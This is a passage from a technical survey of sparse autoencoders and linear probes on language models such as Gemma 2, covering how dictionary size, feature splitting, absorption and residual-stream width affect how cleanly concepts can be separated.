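Lieberum and colleagues found that, at a given L0, larger dictionaries reconstructed the stream more accurately and did less harm to the model's predictions. They note that researchers don't agree on a reliable measure of SAE quality. The training text also matters. Of the types of text they tested, reconstructions did the most harm on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs had trained on mostly English text. A dictionary can lack latents for features that are common in French if its training text contained little French.

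### Why an equal ratio is only a convention

There is no strong reason to keep the expansion ratio the same across models, and Gemma Scope doesn't. A dictionary of 131,072 latents has a ratio of 57 for the 2B model, 37 for the 9B model and 28 for the 27B model.

Keeping the ratio of dictionary size to width fixed also requires many more weights for wider models, because the SAE's size then grows with the square of the width. An SAE has two large matrices with $M \times d$ weights each, so the largest dictionary for Gemma 2 2B has about 4.8 billion weights, nearly twice as many as the model. At the same ratio, an SAE would need 47 billion weights for a width of 7,168 and 244 billion for a width of 16,384.

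In a simple model, the dictionary size should depend instead on how quickly feature frequencies fall off. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat an SAE as $M$ latents to divide among features. In their simplest case, the features are perpendicular and each is either on or off. An active feature adds 1 to the loss as reconstruction error if it has no latent, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. The best SAE therefore gives one latent to each of the $M$ most common features. If the $i$-th most common feature occurs with probability proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, the error from missing features falls as $M^{-\alpha}$.

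This result does not depend on model width. If two models represent the same million features equally often, one in 2,304 dimensions and the other in 16,384, a dictionary of a million latents would be enough for either. That is 434 latents per dimension in the narrower model and 61 in the wider one. Interference could make some features harder for the SAE to learn in the narrower model, but adding latents would not remove the interference.

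### Rare concepts and dead latents

Some of the largest dictionaries with published details are for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model. Each SAE had fewer than 300 active latents per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance. We can't calculate their expansion ratios because Anthropic has not published the model's width.

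| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Remaining latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11.7 million |

Templeton and colleagues count a latent as dead if it never fires in a sample of 10 million tokens. Their largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many that fire. A high share of dead latents can come from the training method, so it doesn't show that the model has no more features. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and found only 7% dead by the same test. They initialised the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a loss term that trained dead latents to explain the remaining error. Without such measures, they saw up to 90% dead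 latents.

Templeton and colleagues also report that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary generally must be to have a latent for it. Michaud and colleagues take this to mean that SAEs learn features roughly in order of frequency. They describe the frequencies as roughly Zipfian, meaning that the $i$-th most common concept is about $1/i$ as common as the first. Under that rule, a dictionary twice as large would have latents for concepts half as common. The rarest concepts in the largest Gemma Scope dictionary would then be 1/64 as common as the rarest in the smallest.

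The number of training tokens also limits which concepts an SAE can learn. A concept that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears about 40 times in the training data for the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries and about 160 times in the data for the largest. A concept may therefore lack a latent because it is too rare for the SAE to learn.

### SAE error in larger models

In 2024, Gao and colleagues tested how the required dictionary size changes with model size. They used models with the same architecture and training setup as GPT-4, from very small ones up to GPT-4 itself. Their SAEs used a rule called TopK, which kept the 32 strongest latents at each token and set the rest to zero. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and the error fell more slowly as their dictionaries grew.

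This result seems to contradict the idea that narrow models are harder to decompose, but it is inconclusive because the models differed in parameter count and pretraining compute, and presumably in width and depth. If larger models represent more features per token, 32 latents cover a smaller share of them.

A dictionary may also reconstruct a narrow model's stream more accurately for geometric reasons unrelated to the model's features. Suppose part of the stream is random noise. By the closest-neighbour formula for random directions, the best of $M$ random latents explains about $2\ln M/d$ of the noise's variance. With a million latents, that is 1.2% in 2,304 dimensions, 0.4% in 7,168 and 0.2% in 16,384. A fixed number of active latents can therefore explain more of the noise in a narrow model. Gao and colleagues note that reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches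 the width. Lower error in a narrow model thus does not prove that its features are easier to find.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) would allow a similar test on open models. It includes SAEs trained on all five sizes of Gemma 3, the successor to Gemma 2. In four layers of each model, the residual-stream SAEs have the same range of dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to about a million, and the same L0 targets of 10, 50 and 150. The expansion ratio therefore varies across models at a fixed dictionary size. The table uses the commonly cited widths.

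| Gemma 3 model | Width $d$ | Ratio with 16,384 latents | Ratio with 1,048,576 latents | L0 of 150 as a share of $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 640 | 26 | 1,638 | 23% |
| 1B | 1,152 | 14 | 910 | 13% |
| 4B | 2,560 | 6.4 | 410 | 6% |
| 12B | 3,840 | 4.3 | 273 | 4% |
| 27B | 5,376 | 3.0 | 195 | 3% |

McDougall and colleagues show only the 1B model in their main plot of reconstruction quality. For that model, larger dictionaries and higher L0 values improved reconstruction but had little effect on how well a language model could describe the latents. A comparison of all five models at the same L0 would need to account for the last column of the table, because 150 latents can describe almost any vector in 640 dimensions better than they can describe one in 5,376. Parameter count also rises about a hundredfold from the smallest model to the largest, so even a careful comparison would not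 isolate the effect of width.

Google's page for the SAEs on one version of the 4B model, *gemma scope 2 4b it*, recommends about 64,000 or 256,000 latents for practical work. The model's width is 2,560, so these sizes give about 26 and 102 latents per dimension.

Lieberum and colleagues measured how evenly the active SAE latents at a token shared their influence on the next-token prediction. The influence was spread more evenly when more latents were active, with no apparent difference between language models or dictionaries of different sizes.

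### Why latents split

Bricken and colleagues described feature splitting in 2023, in a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. A dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 latents had three. One responded mainly to letters in base64 strings, another to digits, and a third to strings that encode ordinary text. Both dictionaries were trained on the same model, and the larger one separated features that the smaller one had merged.

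This kind of splitting can reveal real structure in the model, but a larger dictionary can also reduce its sparsity penalty by assigning latents to combinations of features it already has. Suppose "French" and "news" are perpendicular features of strength 1 that occur together on 1% of tokens. Two latents can describe such a token exactly, with a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. A third latent for "French news" can describe it with a penalty of $\lambda$. If $\lambda = 0.1$, adding the third latent reduces the average penalty by 0.001 per token.

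The SAE could instead use that latent for a new feature. If the new feature has strength 1 and occurs with probability $q$, the latent removes an error of 1 and adds a penalty of 0.1 whenever the feature is active, which reduces the average loss by $0.9q$. The combined latent therefore reduces the loss more unless the new feature occurs on more than about 0.11% of tokens. Lieberum and colleagues consider it plausible that SAEs learn combined latents in practice, and cite Anders and colleagues (2024), who found them in small toy models.

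Feature absorption has the same cause. Chanin and colleagues (2024) studied it using latents for the first letter of a word. A latent for words that start with S may fire on most such words but not on "short", which has its own latent. Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $w$. The stream contains $s + w$ for "short" and $s$ for other words that start with S. An SAE with two latents can represent this in two ways.

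| | Directions of the two latents | Latents active on "short" | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | $s$ and $w$ | both | 0 |
| With absorption | $s$ and $(s+w)/\sqrt{2}$ | only the latent for "short" | 0 |

Both SAEs reconstruct the stream perfectly, but the one with absorption activates one fewer latent on "short", so its sparsity penalty is lower. The encoder can easily keep the general latent inactive on "short" by projecting onto $s - w$, which gives 1 for $s$ and 0 for $s+w$. A researcher who relied on the general latent would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the first letter of "short".

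Neither example involves overlapping features, and neither calculation uses the width of the stream. The savings depend on how often features occur together and on the penalty for an active latent, so both effects could be just as strong in a stream of 16,384 dimensions as in one of 2,304.

### Matryoshka training

One remedy is Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls. It orders the latents and requires several nested parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the stream on their own. For nested sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < M$, the training loss adds up the errors

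$$\sum_{m} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{m}\rVert^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents alone. The early latents can't rely on more specialised ones later in the list, so they tend to stay general.

In the example of "short", suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains only the general latent for S. The error is 1 if this latent fires on "short", because $w$ is left unexplained, and 2 if it does not fire, because both $s$ and $w$ are left unexplained. Not firing still avoids the penalty $\lambda$, but it now adds 1 to the error, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss unless $\lambda$ is very large.

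The best evidence for this remedy comes from Gemma 2 2B. Shi and colleagues summarise results from SAEBench, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues (2025) with more than 200 dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M. When dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction improved for all seven SAE designs, but absorption got worse for all except Matryoshka. At the largest size and moderate L0, a Matryoshka design also scored best on five of eight measures, although its reconstruction was only average. The model stayed the same in this comparison, so the increase in absorption can't be due to a change in model width.

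Matryoshka training assumes that some features are more general than others, and it may do badly where that isn't true. Shi and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 3,200 unrelated, equally frequent features in 100 dimensions. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the feature directions, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered 0.03%. Language probably has many general and specific features, so this test is an extreme case. McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, but they list its effect on feature splitting as an open question.

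### One feature, many latents

A large dictionary can also use many latents for a single feature if that feature has more than one dimension. The days of the week, for example, might lie on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Such a curved set of values is a manifold, and several latents can each cover a small part of it, which Michaud and colleagues call tiling. They trained SAEs on points from a single circle in a plane and found that the loss kept falling slightly as the number of latents rose into the dozens. An SAE with 24 latents trained on this two-dimensional data has an expansion ratio of 12, even though the data contain only one feature and no superposition.

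Tiling matters for dictionary size because it can use up latents that might otherwise represent rare features. Michaud and colleagues assume that the loss on a feature with $m$ latents falls as $m^{-\beta}$, and that feature frequencies again follow $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. The SAE then divides its latents in one of two ways.

- If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to the dictionary.
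- If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, that number grows only as $M^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, because common features take a growing share of the latents.

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for example, the exponent is 0.7, so an SAE with 64 times as many latents (1,048,576 instead of 16,384) would find only about 18 times as many features. A single common manifold can severely reduce the number of features found. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold with a low $\beta$ and all others were simple on-off features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

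It is uncertain whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by firing frequency and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of 0.74 for the SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.57 for the one with 32,000. They infer that $\alpha$ is about 0.5 to 0.7. But they define the exponent as $1+\alpha$, which would make $\alpha$ about −0.26 and −0.43. Taken at face value, these frequencies fall too slowly for tiling to crowd out rare features. But they are weak evidence either way, because splitting, absorption and tiling all change how often latents fire.

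The shape of the manifold gives a better reason to doubt that tiling is common. Michaud and colleagues found that SAEs could use thousands of latents on a high-dimensional sphere, where every point is the same distance from the centre. When the distance varied, as it does for real features because they can be weak or strong, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension of the feature. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument against harmful tiling.

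Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Latents that tile one manifold should have very similar directions. Nearest neighbours in the Gemma Scope dictionaries were more similar than random directions would be, but few pairs were nearly identical. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. Michaud and colleagues checked these latents in a dictionary of 262,144 and found that the neighbours were dead. Many of the live latents responded to single digits or letters. They suggest that the SAE may have begun to tile a manifold during training and then stopped.

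### Error that larger dictionaries leave behind

If all SAE error came from features without a latent, a large enough dictionary would remove it. The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 predicts otherwise. In the notation used here, the error as a fraction of the variance is

$$0.61\,L_0^{0.26}\,M^{-(0.017+0.042\ln L_0)} \;+\; 0.27\,L_0^{-0.085}.$$

The left-hand term falls as the dictionary grows, but the other term doesn't depend on $M$, so it sets a floor on the error. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 51% for 16,384 latents, 36% for a million and 30% for 16 million, with a floor of 20%. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the floor only to 18%. These numbers come from the fitted curve, which applies only when few latents are active. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) also points out that Gao and colleagues fitted it at a single layer, so other layers may have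 different floors.

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's residual stream with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's predictions became about as good as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares the loss with the loss from deleting the stream entirely. Deleting the stream does so much damage that an SAE can score this high even when using it causes a large loss of ability.

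Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor may come from noise or from structure that isn't a sum of sparse directions. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) found that a linear map of the original vector could predict about half of this remaining error, and that larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same contexts as smaller ones. The part of the error the map could not predict seemed to contain fewer features that a larger dictionary might learn.

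Interference could contribute to that remainder, since an SAE's one-step encoder can fail to separate features that a multi-step search would. Engels and colleagues tried such a search with the same dictionary, and it reduced the unpredictable part only very slightly. This suggests that a poor encoder isn't the main cause, although the search could still have failed because the dictionary's directions were wrong. To test whether interference sets the floor, researchers would have to compare floors in models of different widths and account for noise being harder to reconstruct in wider streams.

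### Does splitting show that a narrow model is crowded?

Splitting appears when the dictionary grows and the model stays fixed, so the model's width, features and interference are the same before and after. If "base64" becomes three latents in a larger dictionary, that doesn't show that the model packed three features into too little space. The calculations for "French news" and "short" also show that SAE training can favor splitting or absorbing latents even when no features overlap, and in the tiled circle, several latents cover a single feature.

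Crowding might even delay splitting. To replace a general latent with several specific ones, an SAE has to detect small differences between the cases they cover, such as letters and digits in base64. In a narrow stream, interference from other active features makes these differences harder to detect, so at a given dictionary size, a narrow model could show less splitting than a wide one that represents the same features. It is unclear in advance whether crowding would increase or reduce splitting.

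A direct test would again need models that differ in width but not in training data or parameter count. Researchers would train SAEs on each model at many dictionary sizes, with the same design and several random seeds, and record the size at which latents for a fixed list of general concepts begin to split. Splitting should begin at the same dictionary size $M$ in every model if it depends only on feature frequencies and the sparsity penalty, and at the same ratio $M/d$ if it depends on the number of latents per dimension. Researchers would also need to use probes to check that every model represents the specific concepts, because a latent can't split into features the model doesn't represent.

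The existing collections allow rougher versions of this test. Gemma Scope has series of dictionaries from 16,384 to 524,288 latents for both the 2B and 9B models, and Gemma Scope 2 covers five model widths. In both collections, wider models also have more parameters and may represent finer distinctions, which could explain earlier splitting even if width had no effect. Synthetic data avoids this problem because a generator like the one in *SynthSAEBench* could place the same features, with the same frequencies and strengths, in 768, 2,304 and 7,168 dimensions. Any change in splitting would then have to come from the width.

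## Do concepts separate more cleanly in wider models?

Linear probes often detect concepts more accurately in larger language models. Width may not be the reason, because larger models have also learned more concepts and learned them better. Gemma 2 9B's residual stream is 1.6 times as wide as Gemma 2 2B's, but on a benchmark that covers both, its concepts are no easier to detect or steer along a single direction. In an experiment that varied width from 128 to 1,024 dimensions at a fixed depth, probes for six broad concepts did about equally well at every width.

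### Three tests of separation

The most common test is a linear probe. Researchers collect texts with and without a concept and train a direction $p$ so that the reading $p \cdot h$ separates the two groups. They often score the probe by AUROC, the chance that a random text with the concept gets a higher reading than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Sparse probing gives the classifier only one or a few SAE latents instead of the whole residual stream, so it tests whether the SAE has isolated the concept as well as whether the model represents it.

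In steering, researchers add a multiple of the concept's direction to the residual stream while the model generates text, and check whether the concept appears in it. Side effects, such as broken grammar or an ignored instruction, indicate how much else the steering changed.

All three scores can improve while superposition stays the same. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes for 164 concepts had a median accuracy of 0.65 on the residual stream of an untrained model and 0.998 at the first trained checkpoint, although the width was the same. Sparse probing scores improve if researchers train a better SAE on the same stream. Steering can have milder side effects because a more capable model is more robust to the disturbance, or because researchers chose a better layer or strength.

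Even a high probe score shows only that the information is present, so Shi and colleagues put it near the lower end of a six-level scale of claims about a feature. Stronger claims require changing the feature and measuring the effect on the model's behaviour, as in steering.

### Why a trained probe beats the simple overlap formula

The $\sqrt{k/d}$ estimate of interference assumes that a probe points along the feature's own direction. A trained probe can do better by tilting away from other features. Suppose "French" and "legal text" have unit-length directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ with an overlap of $c$. A reading along $w_1$ gives $f_1 + c f_2$, so legal text adds to the reading for French. The probe

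$$p = \frac{w_1 - c\,w_2}{1-c^2}$$

avoids this, because $p\cdot w_1 = 1$ and $p\cdot w_2 = 0$. With a large overlap of ½, the two probes give these readings for French:

| Active features (each at strength 1) | Reading along $w_1$ | Reading along $p$ |
|---|---|---|
| French only | 1 | 1 |
| Legal text only | ½ | 0 |
| Both | 1½ | 1 |

The tilted probe is longer than $w_1$ by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-c^2}$, or 1.15 here, and it amplifies unrelated noise by the same factor. For two features with the typical overlap at Gemma 2 2B's width, the increase is only 0.02%. But in superposition a probe can't tilt away from every other feature at once, so the best probe tilts away mainly from the ones that are common and strong.

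To find those features, training needs examples in which they vary independently of the concept. Suppose legal texts make up a share $a$ of the French examples and a share $b$ of the others. One simple probe is the difference between the average vectors of the two groups, which is $v = w_1 + (a-b)\,w_2$ if nothing else differs. A legal text in another language then gives a false reading of

$$v\cdot w_2 = c + (a-b).$$

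If $c$ is 0.021 and $a$ exceeds $b$ by 0.3, the false reading is 0.32. Tripling the width to 7,168 lowers it only to 0.31. A probe trained by regression can correct for an imperfect correlation between two features. But if all the French examples, and only the French examples, are legal texts, the probe can't learn from the labels which of the two features to read, whatever the width.

A probe can also separate a small dataset perfectly without having found the concept. In $d$ dimensions, a linear classifier can fit any labelling of $d+1$ points in general position, including random labels. A probe on Gemma 2 2B's stream can therefore fit a thousand examples however they are labelled, and a probe on a wider stream can fit more, so researchers have to score probes on new examples.

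A direction that works well for reading a concept can work poorly for steering. In the table's example, $p$ equals $1.33\,w_1 - 0.67\,w_2$, so adding it to the stream makes the text more French but also less like legal writing.

### Probes on models of different sizes

Wu and Wei's *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) is the largest study to find an improvement with size. They probed 20 models from five families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on six tasks such as detecting false statements and harmful requests. Each example has a near-copy with the opposite label. For instance, a true statement that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army has a false copy with "Marine Corps" instead. This makes it hard for a probe to succeed just by recognising vocabulary.

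On the true-or-false task, the error, defined as 1 − AUROC, fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. With $N$ in billions of parameters, the seven models followed

$$E \approx 0.15\,N^{-0.22},$$

so doubling the size cut the error by about 14%. In the other four families, the cut ranged from 7% to 24%. Larger models also needed fewer labels. The 0.5B model needed 8,200 labels to get halfway from chance to its lowest error, while the 72B model needed 240.

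Interference alone explains these numbers poorly. The commonly cited widths of the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models are 896 and 8,192. With 100 other features active at equal strength and normally distributed noise, even an untilted probe would have an error of 0.017 in the narrow model and practically none in the wide one. To produce the measured errors, about 530 features would have to be active in the smallest model and 1,600 in the largest. That is possible, but a simpler explanation for this task is that a small model may not have learned where Bruce Darnell served, in which case no probe could read that fact from it.

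The 14B and 32B models in this family have the same commonly cited width, 5,120, but the 32B model has more layers and larger MLPs. The fitted curve predicts an error of 0.083 for the 14B model and 0.070 for the 32B model. If measurements confirmed that drop, width could not explain it. But individual models deviate from the curve by up to 0.012, nearly as much as the predicted drop, so the fit doesn't show whether the error really differs between the two models.

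Grammar shows a similar trend with size. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) reports probes of 25 models on 67 datasets, each contrasting grammatical with ungrammatical sentences. The share of datasets on which a probe succeeded ranged from 13% for Pythia-14m to 94% for Qwen3-14B, and parameter count was the best predictor of that share. The models come from different families, so they differ in training data as well as in size and width.

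Other studies find no steady improvement. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) uses probes to test whether a model keeps track of which items in a prompt belong together. In the Pythia family, probe accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 at every size from a billion up. The jump could come from the width, which doubles from 1,024 to 2,048 dimensions between the 410M and 1B models, or from the parameter count, which also more than doubles. If interference were the main limit, we would expect accuracy to keep rising as the models got wider, but it stayed about the same above 1B. The results fit better with the larger models having learned a skill that the smaller ones lack.

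Some tests find no benefit from width because they are too easy, which leaves almost no room for a wider model to do better. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), probes on four models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had an AUROC near 1 at most layers while the models worked on maths problems. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, the probes had an accuracy of at least 0.99 for nearly nine in ten concepts.

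### Hidden concepts and missing ones

A concept that a linear probe fails to detect may still be readable with a nonlinear decoder. *PoolBench* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The neural networks also scored near chance on the concepts that were hard for the linear probes, which were mostly syntactic. This suggests that the concepts were missing from the vectors rather than hidden by interference, but a small network trained on limited data may be unable to separate heavily overlapping features.

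Sarkar and Deka (2026) come closer to isolating width in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*. They trained new models, called students, to imitate Pythia-410M's predictions. All the students had 24 layers, like the original, but their widths ranged from 128 to 1,024. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of linear probes at layer 12. Guessing would score 50.

| Concept | Student, $d$ = 128 | Student, $d$ = 768 | Student, $d$ = 1,024 | Original, $d$ = 1,024 |
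|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is in French | 98.9 | 99.5 | 99.2 | 99.4 |
| Is a legal text | 97.4 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
| Is a medical text | 97.1 | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.6 |
| Is about sports | 94.1 | 97.2 | 97.2 | 96.5 |
| Contains code | 86.9 | 83.6 | 83.8 | 84.0 |
| Is a question | 75.0 | 75.9 | 77.1 | 74.0 |

Parameter count fell along with width, from 405 million in the widest student to 18 million in the narrowest. Together, the two reductions barely affected these concepts, but they more than doubled the distance between the student's predictions and the original model's, from 0.59 nats per token in the widest student to 1.32 in the narrowest.

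Sarkar and Deka attribute the contrast to the level of detail. They trained an SAE on the original model and counted 28,665 live latents, of which 218 were active on average. Their formula for the width needed to hold all the latents gives 1,065 dimensions. It amounts to $k\ln(n/k)$, the same expression as in the toy models. This result implies that a student with 128 dimensions drops 88% of the features. Broad concepts could survive this because each rests on hundreds of features, while losing many narrow features would make the predictions worse.

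The experiment does not confirm that account, because it did not measure which features the students had dropped. The feature count is also doubtful, because it could not exceed the dictionary's 32,768 latents. The probes read an average over all tokens in a passage, which removes much of the interference that varies from token to token. A test on narrow concepts at single tokens would be more likely to reveal an effect of width.

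### Gemma 2 2B and 9B on the same benchmark

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested many methods on the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each. For every layer, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and had another language model write passages that contained them. Each concept had 144 training passages and about 72 test passages. Some test passages were made deliberately difficult by using a related word in a different sense.

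The table averages the two layers of each model. Detection is AUROC, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection, 2B | Detection, 9B | Steering, 2B | Steering, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.947 | 0.938 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.745 | 0.645 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled passages | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
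| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.959 | 0.918 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Prompting | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| Word counts | 0.920 | 0.908 | – | – |

Concepts are no easier to detect in the wider model, with either a linear probe or the difference of averages. The word-count method scores above 0.9 without using the model's activations, so vocabulary alone is enough to get most of the answers. The 2B and 9B tests also differ in difficulty because each layer has its own list of concepts. Word counts do slightly worse on the 9B passages, which suggests that the 9B test is slightly harder. This difference in difficulty could account for the small drop in the probe scores.

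The way Wu and colleagues built the data probably helped the probes too. Passages with a concept came from instructions of a matching type (text, code or maths), while ordinary passages without it came from all three, with 15% from code. For a programming concept, the feature "contains code" is therefore about 85 percentage points more common among the positive examples. In the two-feature calculation, $a-b$ is then 0.85, which is far larger than any likely overlap between directions. The difference of averages would include a large amount of "contains code" but would usually still give the right answer on the test.

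SAE latents chosen by their descriptions did much worse on the 9B model. Choosing them with labelled passages instead, which amounts to sparse probing with one latent, nearly closed the gap between the models. The descriptions therefore seem to be the main problem. Wu and colleagues also note that automatic descriptions often focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the instruction, and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the ratings,

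$$S = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{concept}}}+\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{instruction}}}+\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{fluency}}}},$$

so a serious side effect ruins it. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single zero gives zero. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths, picked the best on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. Stronger steering made every method worse at following instructions.

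Prompting scores rose by half from the 2B to the 9B model, while most methods that add a direction to the stream scored about the same and ReFT-r1 did slightly worse. If concepts interfered less in the wider stream, we might expect steering to have fewer side effects and score higher. The result is weak evidence against reduced interference, because the stream is only 1.6 times as wide, which would lower the noise from interference by about 20% if the number of active features were equal.

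The linear probe was one of the best methods for detection and one of the worst for steering. Tilting may be part of the reason, since a direction that avoids other features when reading can push against them when added. The low ranking of SAEs is disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues, based on tests on Gemma 2 9B, that SAEs can outperform simple baselines, but this dispute concerns methods rather than width.

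### Different dictionaries for the same stream

Testing different SAEs on the same model shows how much a separation score depends on the SAE. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 16,384 to 524,288 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and scored them by sparse probing on 113 classification tasks. With a single latent per task, two common designs, BatchTopK and its Matryoshka version, gained only about 0.6 percentage points in accuracy over this 32-fold increase in dictionary size.

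The accuracy of BeFOND, the paper's method, rose from 77.1% to 78.9%. At the largest size, the Matryoshka SAE reached 77.4%, as did the Gemma Scope SAE, which was trained on 160 times as many tokens. With five latents per task, the differences in accuracy were smaller, and the ranking of methods on other measures changed with dictionary size.

The gap was wider on RAVEL, which tests whether latents can be used to change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. The score averages how often the intended change succeeds and how often the other attributes stay the same. With 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored 0.83, against 0.76 for Gemma Scope and 0.75 for BatchTopK. BeFOND did better than BatchTopK on both parts of the score.

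All of these SAEs read the same 2,304 dimensions, so the improvement can't come from less superposition. Researchers comparing a narrow and a wide model with standard SAEs could mistake a failure of the SAE for crowding in the model.

The methods do handle overlap differently, however. A standard SAE computes each latent from one fixed projection of the stream, while BeFOND adjusts all its latents together over several steps. Vafaii and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could explain. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though the lawn looks the same. Similarly, when an active latent already accounts for part of the vector, BeFOND lowers the evidence for other latents whose directions overlap with it.

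In a mathematical model where features are independently on or off and the vector contains normally distributed noise, a single projection is provably not always enough to calculate the exact probability that a feature is on. If the feature's direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's, no fixed function of a single projection gives the correct probability for every vector, because how much each piece of evidence should count depends on the rest of the vector. This holds at any width, since a wider stream makes typical overlaps between directions smaller but doesn't remove them.

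They also tested the effect of overlap by placing the same number of synthetic features from SynthSAEBench in fewer and fewer dimensions. As overlap increased, BeFOND's dictionary matched the true directions only slightly less well, and its lead over the one-pass SAEs grew. This is better evidence for an effect of width than any of the comparisons between language models, because differences in parameter count and training data can't affect the result. But the test measures how well SAEs recover features, and a linear probe trained on labels might be less affected by overlap.

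Improving the search alone may not be enough. Engels and colleagues gained little by running a multi-step search with an existing dictionary, and Vafaii and colleagues cite an experiment in which Barin-Pacela and colleagues (2026) also found that the dictionary was the limiting factor. BeFOND learns its dictionary together with the multi-step search, which takes more computation.

### When an adjective switches latents off

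Even if each latent seems to have a clear meaning, the set of active latents can change in unexpected ways. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared phrases such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel" in otherwise identical sentences. If the active latents were a simple list of properties, adding "yellow" would add latents and leave those for "shovel" active. The researchers built 200 sequences with up to five adjectives before a noun and recorded which of the noun's latents disappeared.

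Typically, between 20% and 60% of the latents were lost. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with layer depth. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the lost latents had been active earlier in the model's computation. At the noun, around 80% of those had an input to their activation function close to zero, so they had mostly faded rather than been strongly suppressed.

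Interference could cause such losses, because the added direction for "yellow" might push a weakly active latent below its threshold. Absorption could also cause them, if a latent for a more specific phrase activated in place of a general one. Bolik and colleagues consider both explanations incomplete. They point out that Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption, show much the same pattern as other types. But their Matryoshka SAEs were for Gemma 3, and the others were for GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so both the language model and the SAE type differ in this comparison.

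Some of the losses may also be correct. For example, the noun in "a yellow shovel" no longer directly follows the article, so a latent for nouns right after "a" should switch off. The simple list of properties leaves out context that the model may need to predict the next word.

In a synthetic test with 100 features in 50 dimensions, SAEs with enough latents mostly behaved as the simple list predicts. When two features were active together, the active latents were close to the combined set of latents that each feature activated alone. So superposition by itself doesn't have to make the sets unstable. But only two features were active at once, so the test probably involved much less interference than a language model has.

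Model size seems to make little difference to the overall pattern, which Bolik and colleagues describe as broadly consistent from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Across the Gemma 3 models, the commonly cited width rises from 640 to 5,376, which would reduce the noise from a fixed number of active features by a factor of nearly three. If that noise were the main cause of the losses, they should shrink noticeably in the larger models. But they could stay high if those models also have more features active at once. The comparison also doesn't isolate width, because parameter count rises a hundredfold over the same range.

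## Which differences between Gemma 2 2B and a frontier model come from width?

Width is one of the smaller differences between Gemma 2 2B and a frontier model. The table uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4*, as a stand-in for closed models with unpublished widths.

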